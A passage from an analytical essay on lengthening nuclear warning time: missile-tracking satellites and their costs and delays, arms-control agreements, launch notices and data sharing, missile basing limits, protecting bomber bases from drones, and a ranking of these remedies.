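New sensors may win back some time by confirming an attack earlier. The Pentagon's Space Development Agency is building a network of satellites that track missiles by their heat and others that relay the data by laser. GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, puts the plan at 300 to 500 satellites or more and the cost at nearly $35 billion up to 2029. Each satellite needs replacing after about five years, so a network of 400 would need about 80 new ones a year. The satellites orbit so low that each can observe any one area for only about ten minutes, so several would have to follow a missile in turn.

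Satellites would help most against gliders. In the example of a glider flying from Dombarovsky to Minot, radar confirms the attack at minute 18, two minutes before the last moment for a launch order. Tracy and Wright's model glider begins its hot glide about ten minutes after launch. If satellites took two minutes to establish its path, they could confirm the attack at about minute 12, leaving eight minutes to decide instead of two.

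That six-minute gain is a rough estimate, and it requires the United States to accept a second infrared detection in place of radar. It may not require the new satellites, because Tracy and Wright calculated that existing satellites in high orbit can already follow a glider for most of its flight. GAO, however, writes that current systems cannot easily detect, identify or track the hypersonic weapons that rivals are designing, which would make the new network necessary for the gain. If Tracy and Wright are right, most of the gain comes from that rule change, and the new satellites mainly provide a more precise track and a separate system.

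The gain would be small against an ordinary ICBM, because radar detects the warhead by about 10 minutes after launch anyway. No heat sensor can expose a weapon disguised as a satellite before its motor fires.

The satellite network is behind schedule. Spaceflight Now's *New U.S. military satellite constellation takes shape with first launch* reported in September 2025 that the first operational generation would have 126 relay satellites and 28 tracking satellites, with the first tracking launch due in early 2026. Outrocket's launch listing *SDA Tranche 1 Tracking Layer A* now lists one of the tracking launches, carrying seven satellites, for the first half of 2027.

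The relay satellites are further along. Half of them were in orbit by July 2026, although the laser links between them remained unproven (Space Daily, *On July 16, 2026, a Falcon 9 carried 21 more satellites*, 2026). In-orbit checks of the satellites launched that month started slowly but were then going much faster (Jewett, *SDA Director Says Constellation's Tranche 1 Checkouts Progressing Faster*, 2026).

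In July the Space Development Agency ordered another 36 tracking satellites for up to $1.75 billion, or about $49 million each (Dinner (2026), in *Space Force orders 36 more Golden Dome missile-tracking satellites, for $1.75 billion*). GAO objects that the agency awards new contracts every two years regardless of how the previous satellites perform, and that it overestimates how ready its technology is. Military commands told GAO that they knew too little about when, or whether, they would get the promised capabilities. Congress may dissolve the agency into the Space Force (Novelly (2026), in *Space Development Agency resumes key satellite launches after delays, watchdog criticisms*).

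Launches of the next high-orbit warning satellites have been delayed to as late as 2029, and the Space Force wants to cancel the planned polar ones and use satellites in lower orbits instead (Bridges (2026), in *Space Force Retires Aging Warning Satellites*). Polar satellites cover the Arctic, which Russian missiles would cross on their way to the United States. Cancelling them before the low-orbit network works could take away more warning than the network has so far added.

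### Agreements that still work

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. But several older agreements that matter more for false alarms remain in force.

| Agreement | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Connects leaders in Washington and Moscow | In force |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Bans nuclear weapons in orbit | In force, but hard to verify |
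| Accident measures agreement, 1971 | Obliges Washington and Moscow to report unidentified objects on their warning systems, or interference with those systems, if war could result | In force |
| Launch notification agreement, 1988 | Requires 24 hours' notice of American and Russian long-range ballistic missile launches | In force; Russia said in 2023 it would keep to it |
| Hague Code of Conduct, 2002 | Asks members to announce missile and space launches | Voluntary; China has not joined |
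| Intermediate-range missile treaty, 1987 | Banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | Ended in 2019 |
| New START, 2010 | Limited long-range forces, with inspections and a ban on interfering with verification satellites | Ended in February 2026 |

#### Launch notices and a test ban

A launch notice can save officers several minutes of checking, but only if it reaches the warning centre, as the 1995 alarm showed. Wright and Fetter propose strict notice of satellite launches during crises. China made 93 space launches in 2025 and Russia 17, so a two-week crisis would include about four on average. Wright and Fetter also mention that the United States might announce that it would shoot down satellites launched without two days' notice. This policy could start a war if a country rushed to replace a failed reconnaissance satellite and the United States shot down the new one.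 It would also fail to stop an attacker who had filed a notice early and kept postponing the launch.

Wright and Fetter also want the United States, Russia and China to ban flight tests of warheads returning from orbit. A state could disguise a test of the weapon's motor as an ordinary change of orbit, but it would struggle to hide a warhead's re-entry. The ban would not lengthen warning time, but it would make an attacker less sure that the weapon worked, though they concede that this doubt might not be decisive in a crisis. The ban would also have to be defined in a way that still allowed space planes to land.

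#### Protecting sensors and sharing data

A promise not to attack warning satellites would protect the nine minutes of warning they give before radar contact. The new low-orbit network would make such a promise harder to get, because its satellites are also meant to help guide missile-defence interceptors, and Russia and China would be reluctant to spare a system that helps shoot down their missiles. Ukraine had a similar objection in 2024, when it said Russia was using its own warning radars in the war. A narrower promise covering only the high-orbit satellites and the radars facing other nuclear powers would have a better chance of being accepted.

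If nuclear states shared warning data, one could tell another that it had detected no launch. Russian officers sat beside Americans in Colorado around New Year 2000, when both governments feared that the date change would disrupt their computers. Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed later that year to set up a permanent centre in Moscow, but it never opened. Data from a suspected attacker would be hard to trust in a crisis, so sharing works best for odd events in calm times, such as the Norwegian rocket. Peter Hayes of the Nautilus Institute suggests that nuclear states begin by sharing their warning procedures, which he calls a "necessary and minimum" first step. This would expose fewer secrets than sharing live data.

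Fetter and colleagues want a hotline between the military commanders who can launch gliders, and talks in which each side explains what its gliders are for. A call could help when one missile is heading somewhere unexpected, but it is less useful if the caller has to investigate first. India, for example, took two days to acknowledge the missile it accidentally fired into Pakistan in 2022.

#### Moving missiles back

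Limits on where states base missiles would lengthen the shortest flights. The earlier rule for short ranges gives an Oreshnik a flight time to Berlin of about 8 minutes from 1,200 km away and about 13 minutes from 3,000 km, roughly the distance to the Urals. Fetter and colleagues suggest agreed basing zones, or a moratorium on testing or deployment that one side could start alone. Inspectors could check the limits on site, or satellites could be used to check for visible features, like the fins the United States once put on nuclear-capable B-52s.

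A mobile launcher could return within days, but satellites might detect the move, and a few days of warning would be far more useful than the five extra minutes. In 2024, Fetter and colleagues thought such an agreement was unlikely. Since then, Russia has announced that Oreshnik is in service in Belarus, and the United States has shelved its plan to station Dark Eagle in Germany without getting Russia to accept a limit in return.

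### Shelters and spare bases for bombers

The United States keeps almost all its bombers at five home bases. Small Wars Journal's *Cheap Drones, Priceless Targets* (2025) recommends several layers of protection, starting with nets that crews can put up within hours or days. Jammers can stop many drones, but not those that steer themselves or trail a fibre-optic cable. The article also recommends that bases be able to shut off nearby mobile phone networks immediately, because Ukraine used Russia's network to steer its drones in Operation Spiderweb.

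Hardened shelters would protect bombers from small drones but not from a nuclear warhead, so crews would still have to take off quickly after a missile warning. Each shelter takes two or three years to build and costs about $8–9 million, though one big enough for a bomber might cost more. China has built over 400 aircraft shelters in the past decade, and the United States has built 22. The B-2s already have shelters. Even at $18 million each, shelters for all 76 B-52s would cost about $1.4 billion, or 1 per cent of the estimated cost of the Sentinel missile programme.

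Reopening bases closed after the Cold War would force an attacker to strike more places at once, making a plot harder to hide. The article also recommends restricting Chinese purchases of farmland near bases. Such restrictions would do little against a raid like Spiderweb, in which the trucks carrying the drones parked at fuel stations and lay-bys.

Better radars would add some warning. According to the article, guards often see or hear a small drone before radar picks it out. A drone flying at 100 km/h arrives 18 seconds after someone hears it 500 m away, but three minutes after radar identifies it at 5 km. Early-warning radars need the same protection as bombers but cannot work inside concrete, so they would depend on nets, jammers and guards.

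### Ranking the remedies

The ranking below is for the United States and puts giving up launch on warning first. That would give a president hours to decide, but only if he or a successor survives the attack. Washington could do it without a treaty. Most of the agreements would add less time and need a rival's consent, although they could prevent some alarms altogether.

| Remedy | Time gained | Can one state do it alone? | Main cost or objection |
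|---|---|---|---|
| Give up launch on warning | Hours | Yes | Could lose 400 silo missiles |
| Protect a successor | Hours, if the silo missiles can wait | Yes | May look like preparation for war |
| Delegate authority | Hours, if the silo missiles can wait | Yes | Unauthorised or mistaken use |
| Protect warning satellites | Avoids losing about 9 minutes | Partly, with spare satellites | They also serve missile defence |
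| Confirm gliders by infrared | About 6 minutes, against gliders only | Yes | Weaker second check; about $35 billion if it needs the new network |
| Move missiles back | About 5 minutes for Berlin | Only its own missiles | Little trust between Russia and NATO |
| Protect bomber bases | Up to 3 minutes against drones, none against missiles | Yes | Money and building time |
| Launch notices, shared data and hotlines | Perhaps a few minutes of checking | Only its own notices | Rivals may not believe them |
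| Ban FOBS re-entry tests | None directly | No | May not hold in a crisis |
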